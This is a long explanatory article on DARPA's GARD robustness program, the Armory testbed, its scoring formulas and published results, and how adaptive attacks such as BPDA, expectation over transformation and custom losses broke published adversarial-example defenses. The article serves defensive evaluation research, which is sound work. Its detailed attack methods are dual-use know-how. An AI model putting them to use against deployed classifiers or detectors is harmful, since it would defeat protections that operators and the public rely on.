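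For most of the CARLA scenarios, Armory offered two patch attacks. One uses differentiable rendering, so the attacker can trace the detector's error back through the rendering to the patch's pixels. The other uses rendering that blocks this path. Such a block can protect a defense by accident, and here it comes from the evaluators' own software, so it can weaken the test. A detector may also respond differently to computer-generated streets than to real ones, so simulated results are less certain.

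### What became of the tools

Armory's development ended with GARD. Its releases had followed the program's evaluations, and version 0.19.0, released in October 2023, was for the eighth evaluation. Two small corrections came after it, and Two Six archived the code in 2024.

Turek did not say which GARD tools the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had received by March 2024. According to DefenseScoop, he called the office, formed in 2022, a natural recipient because DARPA does early-stage research and the office could spread tools more widely.

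The documentation for Armory Library, Two Six's successor to Armory, lists the DARPA contract and a US Army contract for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) as its sources of funding, according to the copy on Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* page. JATIC is the Pentagon's effort to build shared software for testing AI, so it has helped fund at least one tool that descends directly from GARD.

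Armory Library is an ordinary Python package, so it is simpler to install than its predecessor, but it does less. It still takes its standard attacks from ART. Armory's *Getting Started* guide covers image classification and object detection. The documentation listed attacks on training data only as planned, so GARD's poisoning, speech and video tests appear to have no equivalent yet. The library tests a model first on clean data, then on attacked data, and then with a defense in place. A tester who reuses the attacked images from the second stage in the third is again running an oblivious attack.

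Few people seem to use it. Ecosyste.ms counted 61 downloads in one month, and three contributors made a year's worth of changes. In March 2026, the index listed the latest change as about eight months old, which would be mid-2025.

ART is now a graduated project of the Linux Foundation's AI and data arm, a status for mature projects, and has about 5,900 stars on GitHub, compared with 18 for Armory Library. In March 2026 Cankurt described ART's development as active and gave version 1.20.1, from July 2025, as the latest release. Cankurt also wrote that ART handles images, tables, audio and video, but did not mention language models. Armory Library can load models from a popular collection that includes many language models, but its documented tests are for images.

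Defense testers can also use ART through HEART, an open library that adds its own functions to ART's attacks. HEART's *DoD Tutorial* describes a hypothetical, nearly invisible sticker that makes a drone's detector mistake a tank for a civilian car. *How to Simulate Black Box Attacks* demonstrates attacks on a model for drone imagery, including HopSkipJump, which needs only the labels the model returns. *How to Create Defenses* calls adversarial training the "gold standard" and says that a defense may work well against black-box attacks but badly against white-box ones, or the reverse. Its section on certified defense, which comes with a proof that no change within the budget can alter the output, was still marked "TODO".

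NIST's testbed, Dioptra, is also open source. Armory runs one evaluation at a time from a configuration file, while Dioptra is a service that a group can share, with a web interface for designing experiments, running them and tracking the results. Dioptra therefore suits an organization that has to document many tests over several years, and Armory is handier for one team testing one defense. With either tool, a skilled person still has to adapt the attack to the defense.

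## How defenses were scored, with the published results

An Armory run produces figures such as a model's accuracy on clean and attacked images. In its 2019 call for proposals, DARPA defined two scores that combine these figures and set targets for both. The scores use accuracy under four conditions:

| Symbol | Attack | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| N | No | None |
| P | Yes | None |
| B | Yes | The baseline defense |
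| M | Yes | The new defense |

### DFOM and DIBD

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that a defense restores:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

Suppose an attack lowers a model's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.10, and a new defense raises it to 0.50. The defense recovers 0.40 of the 0.80 lost, so its DFOM is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5. A defense that recovers all the lost accuracy scores 1, one that recovers none scores 0, and one that lowers accuracy further scores below 0.

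Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) divides the accuracy that the new defense restores by the accuracy that the baseline restores:

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

If the baseline defense in the same example reaches 0.30, the DIBD is 0.40 / 0.20 = 2. A score above 1 means the new defense beats the baseline, which DARPA called the ultimate goal.

DARPA also listed a simpler measure, N − M, which is the accuracy still lost to the attack with the defense in place. It warned that testers could game this measure by pairing a weak attack with a weak defense. For example, if an attack lowers accuracy only from 0.90 to 0.88 and the defense does nothing, N − M is just 0.02, which makes the defense look effective. The DFOM is 0, which is correct because the defense had no effect.

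A weak attack can still inflate the DFOM. The formula doesn't require the attack on the defended model to be as well designed as the attack on the undefended model. A tester can use a strong attack on the undefended model to get a low P, then reuse the same altered inputs on the defended model and get a high M.

DARPA set these targets, which a defense had to exceed:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
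|---|---|---|---|
| Images, DFOM | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Images, DIBD | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| Audio and video, DFOM | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Audio and video, DIBD | 1.3 | 10 | 100 |

Both scores vary with the choice of test inputs, so DARPA asked for their distribution, for instance as a histogram. It wrote that the targets "must be in the 90th percentile" of the results. If a tester scores 20 random batches of images, this could mean that 18 of them must beat the target, or that only the best two must. The first reading makes more sense for a program about guarantees, but the second is closer to the wording.

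Besides checking defenses against the targets, DARPA planned to consider how much computing power and energy each defense uses, what kinds of error it makes, and how much access the attack needs. It noted that a defense might exceed its target and still take too much computing power to be practical.

### JPEG compression on satellite images

The satellite-image test gives enough figures to work out a DFOM. According to Armory, the undefended model labels 93% of clean images correctly. A universal perturbation, which is one faint pattern added to every image, lowers this to 6%. JPEG compression, the baseline defense, raises it to 40%. Treating compression as the defense under test gives

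DFOM = (0.40 − 0.06) / (0.93 − 0.06) = 0.34 / 0.87 ≈ 0.39.

That is above the Phase 1 target of 0.3. JPEG compression dates from the early 1990s, and nobody designed it as a defense. Here it lowers accuracy on clean images only from 93% to 92%. It would not have met the other Phase 1 target, because the baseline's own DIBD is always 1.

Against a patch, the same defense fails. The patch lowers accuracy to 23%, and compression lowers it further, to 21%:

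DFOM = (0.21 − 0.23) / (0.93 − 0.23) = −0.02 / 0.70 ≈ −0.03.

The likely reason is that a patch, unlike a faint perturbation, can use large, bold shapes that survive compression.

Both results come from a grey-box test, because the evaluators made the attacked images using the undefended model. An attacker who knew about the JPEG compression could use the same images or look for better ones, so the defense would score at most 0.39 against that attacker, and possibly much less.

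Testers who rerun the test can easily mislabel it. The sample configuration for the ready-made satellite images in Armory's *Adversarial Datasets* lists the attacker's knowledge as "white". That is correct for the network without a defense, but if a tester adds a defense to the file, the test becomes grey-box while the label stays "white".

### A ceiling on DIBD

Dividing the top and bottom of the DIBD formula by N − P shows how the two scores are related:

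DIBD = DFOM of the new defense / DFOM of the baseline

If a defended model under attack can do no better than the undefended model on clean inputs, M cannot exceed N, and the new defense's DFOM cannot exceed 1. Therefore

DIBD ≤ 1 / (DFOM of the baseline) = (N − P) / (B − P).

With JPEG as the baseline against the universal perturbation, the ceiling is 0.87 / 0.34, or about 2.6, which is below the Phase 3 target of 3. To reach the target, a defense would need an accuracy of 0.06 + 3 × 0.34 = 1.08, but accuracy cannot exceed 1.

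The earlier targets were possible to meet. In Phase 1, a defense needed about 32% accuracy to meet the DFOM target and 50% to meet the DIBD target. In Phase 2, it needed 67% and 74%.

A defense can reach a DIBD of 3 only if the baseline restores no more than a third of the lost accuracy. DARPA's target of 100 for audio and video requires a baseline that restores no more than 1%. For a video model whose accuracy falls from 92% to zero, the baseline would have to get fewer than one video in a hundred right. DARPA noted that research on audio and video was far behind research on images, so it probably expected known defenses to restore almost none of the lost accuracy there.

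The target was a DIBD above 100, which the tests were too small to produce. Armory's reference results for video come from 100 clips, so accuracy changes in steps of 0.01. The smallest improvement a baseline can make is 0.01, and the largest any defense can make is 1. The highest possible DIBD is therefore 1 divided by 0.01, or 100.

DIBD is also misleading when the baseline lowers accuracy, as JPEG did against the satellite patch. In that case B − P was −0.02, so a defense that restored accuracy to 90% would score 0.67 / −0.02, or about −34, while one that lowered accuracy to 15% would score −0.08 / −0.02 = 4 and pass Phase 3. Testers have to check that the baseline helps before using the score.

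The highest possible score also depends on the baseline. DARPA's call gave the Madry defense, a standard form of adversarial training, as an example. If a baseline like that restored 60% of the lost accuracy, the highest possible score would be 1.7, below even the Phase 2 target for images. High scores are easier to reach against a weak baseline, but they mean less.

### Results for video and satellite images

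The testers published reference results for many other tasks. The figures below come from Armory and, for simulated driving scenes, from its *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* and *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*. The DFOM values are calculated from the published figures, treating the baseline defense as the one under test.

| Task and measure | Attack | N | P | B | DFOM of baseline | Test size |
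|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in video, accuracy | Frame saliency, smallest budget | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 100 |
| Actions in video, accuracy | Frame saliency, largest budget | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 100 |
| Actions in video, accuracy | Frame border, 10% of the frame | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 100 |
| Radar and optical images, accuracy | Patch, 5% of the image | 0.583 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 1,000 |
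| Objects in satellite images, mAP | Masked PGD, 75 × 75 pixels | 0.284 | 0.071 | 0.094 | 0.11 | 100 |
| Objects in satellite images, mAP | Robust DPatch, 75 × 75 pixels | 0.284 | 0.184 | 0.146 | −0.38 | 100 |
| Simulated overhead views, mAP | Robust DPatch | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 | −0.14 | 20 |
| Simulated overhead views, mAP | Adversarial Patch | 0.65 | 0.05 | Missing | – | 20 |
| Tracking one pedestrian, overlap | Patch | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 20 |
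| Tracking several pedestrians, HOTA | Robust DPatch | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.34 | −2.0 | 20 |

Mean average precision (mAP) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a detector finds and labels objects. Overlap measures how closely a tracker's box matches the true one, and HOTA combines how well a tracker finds people and how well it keeps track of who is who. The Masked PGD attack takes many small gradient steps but changes only the pixels inside a patch. Robust DPatch and Adversarial Patch also place a pattern in one area, and are designed to make it work even when its position or lighting changes.

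The video task, UCF101, is to recognize which of 101 actions a clip shows. The baseline defense is ordinary video compression. Frame saliency attacks spread small changes over the pixels. Compression restores accuracy from zero to 81% at the smallest attack budget, which lets a pixel change by only about one of its 256 brightness levels, but to only 23% when the limit is four levels. A frame border attack instead puts a pattern around the edge of the picture. Compression restores only 3% accuracy when the border covers a tenth of the frame and none when it covers a fifth.

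The same model and defense therefore have a DFOM of 0.88 or 0.03, depending on the attack. A score of 0.88 would meet the Phase 2 target, while 0.03 would miss the Phase 1 target. DARPA recognized that DFOM depends on how defensible a scenario is. These results suggest that DIBD does too, although DARPA preferred it for comparisons across scenarios because it expected a consistent baseline to account for the difference. A perfect defense would have a DIBD of 1.1 against the weakest frame saliency attack, too low even for Phase 1, and about 31 against the smallest frame border.

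Accuracy can also overstate an attack's effect. Under one form of frame saliency attack, the undefended model never ranked the correct action first, but ranked it in the top five for 96% of clips. The attack would hardly matter to a person choosing from a list of five suggestions. The frame border attack lowered the top-five figure to 25% or less.

Armory's *So2Sat Multimodal Image Classification Baseline Evaluation* tests a model that combines radar and optical images of the same place to decide which of 17 climate zones it belongs to. The attacker could alter the data from only one sensor, but altering either one cut accuracy from 58% to zero, so the second sensor did not protect this model. JPEG compression restored none of the lost accuracy. DIBD is undefined here because B − P is zero.

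In Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation*, JPEG compression lowered the detector's mAP on clean satellite images from 0.284 to 0.232, a loss of 0.052. It restored at most 0.023 under any of the six attacks, so an operator who expects few attacks would be better off without it. Neither score penalizes a defense for lowering performance on clean inputs, because N is the accuracy of the undefended model.

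Using N from the undefended model avoids crediting a defense merely because its score drops less under attack. Under the 75-pixel Robust DPatch attack, mAP fell by 0.086 with compression and by 0.100 without it, but the model with compression started lower and finished lower, at 0.146 against 0.184. Its DFOM is negative.

JPEG compression did no better against patches rendered onto green screens. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, the masked PGD attack made the detector report the attacker's chosen object 99% of the time, with or without compression. Robust DPatch succeeded 56% of the time without compression and 61% with it. On the older APRICOT photographs of printed patches, much heavier compression lowered the detector's mAP for the attackers' intended objects from 5.7% to 4.6%, but it also lowered mAP for real objects from 8.8% to 7.8%, according to Armory.

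### Simulated streets and the missing results

On simulated overhead views, the detector's mAP fell from 0.65 to 0.43 under Robust DPatch, whose rendering blocks gradients, and to 0.05 under Adversarial Patch, whose rendering is differentiable. A tester who ran only Robust DPatch would have concluded that the detector kept two-thirds of its performance. The gap is wider in later Armory results, where mAP fell from 0.78 to 0.69 under Robust DPatch and to 0.01 under Adversarial Patch. Ecosyste.ms lists the version of Armory with these results as the one for GARD's seventh evaluation.

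The table lacks the result a tester would most want, a score for JPEG compression under Adversarial Patch. The evaluators gave none because their version of JPEG was "not fully differentiable". The same score is missing from their results for color-only street scenes and for tracking several pedestrians. Their explanation implies that they meant to attack the defended detector, since reusing images made on the undefended detector would not have required gradients through the compression step. They could have replaced that step with a differentiable approximation, as BPDA does. Because they did not, the only scores for JPEG in these tests come from the weaker attack.

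At least some of the early robustness of detectors that use both color and depth probably came from the test rules. In the January 2022 tests, whose rules protected the depth data, Armory recorded losses of 0.02 to 0.04 mAP. In later street scenes without that protection, Armory recorded a drop in mAP from 0.90 to 0.81 under Robust DPatch and to 0.50 under Adversarial Patch. The comparison is rough because the dataset also changed between the two sets of tests.

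The ceiling on DIBD assumed that M cannot exceed N, but with these detectors it can. In one overhead test, Robust DPatch lowered mAP only from 0.78 to 0.77, and the defended detector scored 0.81 under attack. The DFOM is therefore 0.04 / 0.01 = 4, four times the score of a perfect defense. It is this high because the attack failed and the defended detector was already better on clean images. The defense was probably something other than JPEG, since the evaluators could also run Adversarial Patch against it. Under that stronger attack, the defended detector scored 0.05 on the same images and the undefended one scored 0.20.

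A single mAP figure also may not show which errors an attack caused. In another of Armory's overhead tests, Robust DPatch lowered mAP from 0.74 to 0.32, although the detector still found 78% of the real objects, compared with 80% before. The drop came from false detections, which rose from about 4 per image to 30. A targeted version of Adversarial Patch produced 71 false detections per image but left mAP at 0.60, perhaps because most of them were of one object class and mAP averages over classes.

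Most of the CARLA tests are small, with 15 to 31 images or 20 videos. The January 2022 street tests used 10 images for each of three patch sizes, and the color-only detector's clean mAP, measured without an attack, was 0.43, 0.48 and 0.38 on the three groups. If the choice of images can move the score by 0.10, JPEG's effect of −0.03 on the overhead views could be chance, but a fall from 0.65 to 0.05 is far too large to be. Even with 100 videos, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The samples are probably small because the attacks take so much computation. Robust DPatch took up to 2,000 steps on each image.

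### Speech

Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* measures speech recognition by word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. Lower is better, so the signs in the DFOM formula reverse. The recognizer had an error rate of 0.10 on clean speech. A gradient attack raised this to 0.46 with noise at 20 decibels, which means that the speech had 100 times the power of the noise. With MP3 compression as the defense, the rate was 0.53:

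DFOM = (0.46 − 0.53) / (0.46 − 0.10) ≈ −0.19.

MP3 compression raised the error rate in all six tests in which the attacker wanted any wrong transcript and the sound took a single path. In the two tests with the faintest changes, it added 0.03 to the error rate, no more than it adds for clean speech. The evaluators used 100 recordings for the gradient attack and 1,000 for Kenansville, a method that removes quiet parts of the sound and needs no gradients.

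Nine of the table's 18 rows have no score for the defended model. Three of them are for the attack that was incompatible with MP3 compression. The other six are for gradient attacks designed to work both directly and through a simulated echo. Those six include the most damaging untargeted attack (one where the attacker wants any wrong transcript), which raised the undefended model's error rate to 0.96 at 20 decibels.

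Word error rate can also miss the point of an attack. If a speaker says "he is a good person" and the transcript has "bad" instead of "good", only one word in five is wrong, but the meaning is reversed. The evaluators therefore ran attacks that tried to change a few key words, and recorded whether each transcript contradicted the original sentence:

| Noise level | Contradictions, no defense | Contradictions, MP3 compression |
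|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5% | 7% |
| 20 dB | 98% | 96% |
| 30 dB | 95% | 79% |
| 40 dB (faintest) | 53% | 34% |

If accuracy means the share of transcripts that agree with the original sentence, MP3 compression has a DFOM of 0.01 at 20 decibels, 0.16 at 30 and 0.44 at 40, so it helps most against the faintest noise. Someone who looked only at the 40-decibel results could report that it passes Phase 1. But with word error rate and an untargeted attack, also at 40 decibels, its DFOM is negative. A single score for "the speech defense" would be meaningless because both figures are correct.

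### Poisoning

DFOM works poorly for poisoning because a good backdoor barely lowers overall accuracy. In the German traffic sign test, a model sorts signs into 43 classes, and the attacker wants it to misread one of them when a trigger appears. If the classes were equal in size, a backdoor that worked every time would lower total accuracy by at most 1/43, or 2.3 percentage points. N − P would be so small that minor chance differences could change the score greatly.

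The evaluators reported the attack's success rate and three measures of accuracy. Armory's *Poisoning* explains that all four figures are high when an attack is well executed. The attacker wants a model that works well enough for its owner to deploy and fails only when the attacker chooses.

GARD's poisoning researchers also devised two measures of bias, both of which compare typical and unusual examples within a class. The first is the difference in accuracy between the two groups after a model is trained on filtered data. If the model gets 95% of the typical stop signs right but only 70% of the unusual ones, its bias is 0.25. The second is the difference in the share of each group that the filter throws away. A defense could block every backdoor and still score badly on these measures. Armory's later documentation still listed the baseline results for attacks that poison an object detector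 as "to be added."

### The funded teams' scores

All of these results are for simple reference defenses. DARPA does not appear to have published a DFOM or DIBD for any defense that a GARD team built, so outsiders cannot tell whether any team met even the first-phase targets.

Results from the testbed team's tests of the other teams' work almost certainly exist, because DARPA's call required the team to deliver them. Draper told the Open Source Initiative that all of GARD's research was public, and the teams had to produce papers and code. But the program's public page, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, lists a testbed, a toolbox, a dataset and training materials as its products, and has no table of results.

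Outsiders could run a team's published defense in Armory. According to Ecosyste.ms, the old Armory code has an open license, although a notice on it reserves the code for GARD's performers. To reproduce an official score, outsiders would also need the attack that the evaluators adapted to that defense, with the same settings and test images.

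## How an adaptive attack on a defense is built

Most papers that break defenses with adaptive attacks present only the attack that finally worked. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) also records the first guesses and failed attempts on 13 defenses. DARPA paid for part of the work.

### From a guess to a working attack

Tramèr and colleagues first read each paper for reasons its tests might have missed something. They then read the source code, which could settle what the paper left unclear. In one paper, the main text and the appendix described different attacks, and only the code showed which one the designers had run.

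Next they wrote a loss, a number that should rise as the attack gets closer to success. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), raises it in small steps:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵢ, y)) )

Here xᵢ is the image after i steps, y is the correct label, α is the step size and L is the loss. Proj moves any pixel outside the perturbation budget to the nearest allowed value. By default L is the cross-entropy, the error that most classifiers are trained to reduce. Some defenses make cross-entropy a poor guide for the attack, so the tester has to choose another loss.

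One defense, for example, trained a network g to place each image near a fixed point μ for its class, and the classifier picked the class with the nearest point. An ordinary cross-entropy attack left it with 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Tramèr and colleagues looked at the raw class scores and found the highest near 0 and the rest near −200. Cross-entropy depends on the exponentials of these scores, and e⁻²⁰⁰ is about 10⁻⁸⁷, so the gradient all but disappears. They divided the scores by a large constant, a trick that had broken an older defense, but accuracy fell only to 18%. Rescaling the scores should not help an attack at all, so even this small gain suggested that the loss was wrong. They then minimized the distance that the classifier itself uses,

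‖g(x′) − μₜ‖²,

where x′ is the altered image, for each wrong class t in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5%.

Tramèr and colleagues found that, for all 13 defenses, the attack that worked was simpler than the one it replaced. One classifier combined four terms into each class score, and its designers had tested it by attacking all four at once. Only one term mattered much, and attacking it alone brought accuracy below 5%. Simple attacks are also easier to repair when they fail, because the tester can more easily tell which part is at fault.

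Sometimes the loss function is fine, but the defense's designers stopped the attack too early. One team trained several models to differ in their wrong answers and reported 48% accuracy under attack. They had run PGD for ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget, so a single step in the wrong direction would keep the attack from using the full budget. Steps three times as long reduced accuracy to 26%. With 250 steps it fell to 10%, and with three attempts per image to 7%. A different algorithm, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back toward the original, succeeded on the remaining images.

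### When the gradient points the wrong way

The rounding defense for the truck classifier gave a gradient of zero, which a tester would soon notice. Gradient masking can be harder to spot. Suppose another defense passes each measurement through the function

r(x) = 2 · round(x) − x,

where round(x) is x to two decimal places. The result never differs from x by more than 0.01, so the classifier works almost as before, and the input (0.5, 0.6) still scores 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.3. But between its jumps r falls as x rises, with a slope of −1. The computed gradient of the score is therefore (−3, 2) instead of (3, −2).

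An attacker who follows this gradient to lower the score will raise x₁ and lower x₂. The score falls to about 0.275 over the first 0.005, then jumps back up. At the edge of the budget, the attack reaches (0.6, 0.5), which scores 0.8. The classifier is now more confident that the input is a truck, so the defense looks robust.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which got the attacker past simple rounding, works here too. On the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the attacker treats r(x) as x:

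∇ₓ F(r(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ F(u), evaluated at u = r(x),

where F is the classifier behind the defense. If x is a poor substitute for r(x), the attacker chooses another differentiable function g and multiplies by its derivative. Here the repaired gradient is (3, −2), and following it leads to (0.4, 0.7), which scores −0.2. The truck disappears.

An attacker can also recover the gradient by measuring the slope over a longer distance. With x₂ held at 0.6, the score rises from 0 at x₁ = 0.4 to 0.6 at x₁ = 0.6, so the slope is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, the same as in the undefended model.

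Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against a defense called thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of on-off digits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The digits change in jumps, so the researchers replaced the jumps with ramps on the backward pass. The designers' own attack had left the model 50% accurate, but BPDA cut accuracy to 1% with half the perturbation budget. The designers also reported 80% accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training. BPDA reduced that to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The model had learned to resist only the weak attack that its designers used in training.

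Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA works far less well, or not at all, if the attacker also uses the approximation to compute the model's output. Tramèr and colleagues treat it as a last resort, suitable only for steps that are almost differentiable. For k-Winners-Take-All, which deliberately makes the model's output discontinuous, they instead estimated the slope from 20,000 small random changes to each image.

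### Random and very deep defenses

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defense's design. Steps without a usable derivative are one cause, and randomness is another. If a defense transforms its input at random, each gradient describes only one draw, and the next draw may need a different change. The attacker therefore averages:

∇ₓ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y),

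where t₁ to tₙ are separate draws of the random transformation and f is the classifier. This is Expectation over Transformation, which APRICOT's designers used to make patches work from many angles.

One defense resized each image and padded its edges at random. Its designers tested attacks on a few fixed patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They called an attack on the full range of patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues sampled the patterns at each step of their attack and reduced accuracy to zero.

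Where an attack averages over a defense's randomness affects how well it works. Mixup Inference blends each input with random other images. Its designers tested it by averaging several finished attacks, each of which had failed. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients within every step of the attack, which lowered accuracy from 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the blending.

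A gradient can also shrink to nothing or grow without limit when a defense runs its input through a long chain of computations, such as using a second network to search for a "clean" version of each image. The attacker can then write the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the cleaning step leaves unchanged, and search over z. Because the cleaning step doesn't change these images, the attacker can leave it out of the gradient calculation and avoid the bad gradient.

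### Fooling a classifier and its detector together

Some defenses include a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. A tester could add a term for the detector to the attack's loss function, but one term often dominates the other.

A neater approach is to make the altered image look ordinary inside the model. The Odds Are Odd, a detector, adds noise to each input and checks how much the class scores change. PGD tends to produce images that the model classifies with abnormal confidence, while attacks that seek the smallest change produce images so close to the boundary that noise flips the answer. The detector catches both. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image xₜ from another class and minimized

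‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²,

where z stands for the raw class scores. The altered image then had the scores of a normal image. The detector, which was supposed to catch 71% of attacks, caught 17%. When the attackers also averaged over the noise, it caught none, so it flagged attacked images less often than clean ones.

The other approach is to choose a target. Asymmetrical Adversarial Training gives each class its own detector, and the detector for the predicted class must approve the input. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for wrong classes, which might not be the one that mattered. Tramèr and colleagues chose a wrong class t and maximized

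- zₜ − max(zᵢ for i ≠ t), until it exceeds a small margin κ
- hₜ(x′), the score from the detector for class t, after that

They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. Accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

In a second version of this defense, the detectors classify the input by picking the class with the highest score. The designers' attack used the highest score among the wrong classes as the loss to maximize. Suppose the right class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3. If the attack raises both by 2, the loss goes from 3 to 5, but the right class still wins. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, because even a perfect optimizer could maximize it without causing a misclassification. A consistent loss has to measure the gap between the two scores.

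### Signs that the attack itself has failed

A high accuracy under attack can mean a strong defense or a broken attack. Athalye and colleagues list results that should make a tester suspect the attack:

- A single large step succeeds more often than many small ones.
- An attack without gradients beats one with them.
- Random changes within the budget succeed where the gradient attack fails.
- An attack with no budget at all fails on some inputs.

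The altered truck classifier shows the third sign. A tester who moved both measurements by 0.1 in random directions would succeed a quarter of the time, while the gradient attack never does. Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its designers' own results, where examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

Impossible results are another clue. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1 can turn every image the same gray, so no classifier can beat chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. The designers of a defense based on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy against changes that large, and cited the same results as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues found that the implementation took logarithms of values that an earlier step had pushed close to 0 or 1,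 which made the gradients numerically unstable. After removing those steps, they soon reduced the defense's accuracy to below 20%.

In another case, the designers' version of PGD left out the sign function, which was either a bug or, by their account, an unusual design. The size of each step therefore depended on the size of the gradient, which could be 10⁻⁵ or less when the model was confident. At one budget, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy loss and over 32% with a different loss. The difference is normally a few percentage points.

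Testers can't prove that a better attack doesn't exist, so they have to decide when to stop. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, they doubled the number of steps and tried ten starting points, and accuracy fell by only one more point. The defense was simple and had no obvious way to mask gradients, so they judged that they were near its true accuracy under attack. If the designers change a defense after such a test, the result no longer applies, and someone has to attack the new version.

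### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. In slides about the study, they counted 13 defense papers there. They tested all nine that claimed white-box security without a mathematical proof.

| Defense | Source of masking | Images | Accuracy under the new attack |
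|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | No usable derivative | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding an image from clean patches | No usable derivative, randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | No usable derivative | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
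| PixelDefend | Very deep computation | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Very deep computation | Handwritten digits | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of these as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. PixelDefend counts as completely broken because its accuracy fell to 9%, and random guessing would get 10%. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the nearest one that a generator network can produce. The attackers found adversarial images that a perfect search would return unchanged, but Defense-GAN's actual search often missed them. They then used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time.

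The rows are not directly comparable, because the budgets and datasets differ. The local intrinsic dimensionality result is also a special case, because the method's designers proposed it as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense. It failed even against attacks that were not designed to evade it.

The two defenses that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either one's accuracy below what its designers claimed.

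### Thirteen defenses with better tests

Tramèr and colleagues estimated that designers ran adaptive tests on almost none of their defenses in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr's team still got past all 13 defenses they chose, using only known techniques.

| Defense | Earlier result | Result of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50% accuracy | 0.16% |
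| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| Fixed point for each class | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| EMPIR, models of mixed numerical precision | 13.5% at a budget of 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
| Generative classifiers | No single figure | 1% |
| ME-Net, which drops and rebuilds pixels | 35% | 15% |
| Mixup Inference, with adversarial training | 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, two versions | 30% and 55% | 11% and 37% |
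| The Odds Are Odd | Detects 71% of attacks | Detects none |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength, another detector | No single figure | Under 1% accuracy, detects none |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed | About 15 changed pixels typically suffice |
| Temporal dependency, for speech | Some attacks fail even with no budget | All attacks succeed |

The "circumvented" defenses failed to different degrees. Several lost all their accuracy, while Mixup Inference and one version of Asymmetrical Adversarial Training kept more than a third of theirs. Each of those two still lost its advantage over ordinary adversarial training, ending up about level with it or slightly below. The speech detector made attacks only slightly harder, raising the typical change to the sound from 41 to 46 units on a scale of 65,536.

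In the conference version of their study, Tramèr and colleagues note that three of the 13 papers had no explicit adaptive analysis, and in the longer version they write the same of a fourth. The claim that nearly all these designers had run adaptive tests is therefore a little generous. The other nine papers are more worrying, because their designers had tried to break their own defenses and still overestimated them. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without asking whether it suited the new one.

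### What the selection can and cannot show

The 2018 study covered every defense of one kind at a single conference, so the defenses weren't chosen for being easy to break. But nine papers from one year are a small sample, and the study left out defenses with proofs of robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues drew the defenses in their 2020 study from three leading conferences. They picked defenses that illustrated different ideas and skipped any they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen. They settled the list before running the attacks and published every result, so they did not select for successful attacks. But they sometimes chose a defense because it looked suspicious. They took k-Winners-Take-All because it masks gradients on purpose, and ME-Net because it resembled defenses that others had already broken.

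The sample was not random, so 13 failures out of 13 cannot be used to estimate how often published defenses fail. Even in a random sample, a true failure rate of 80% would produce 13 failures in a row about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The sample does show that a defense can fail even after a top conference has accepted it, its code has been released and its designers have run an adaptive test. The designers of 12 of the defenses replied to Tramèr and colleagues and agreed that the attacks succeeded.

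The ideas behind the defenses may still have merit despite these results. Tramèr and colleagues attacked ME-Net's classifier with the pixel-dropping step removed and could not get its accuracy below 10%, although the designers had trained it without adversarial examples. Training on damaged images had apparently made it slightly robust.

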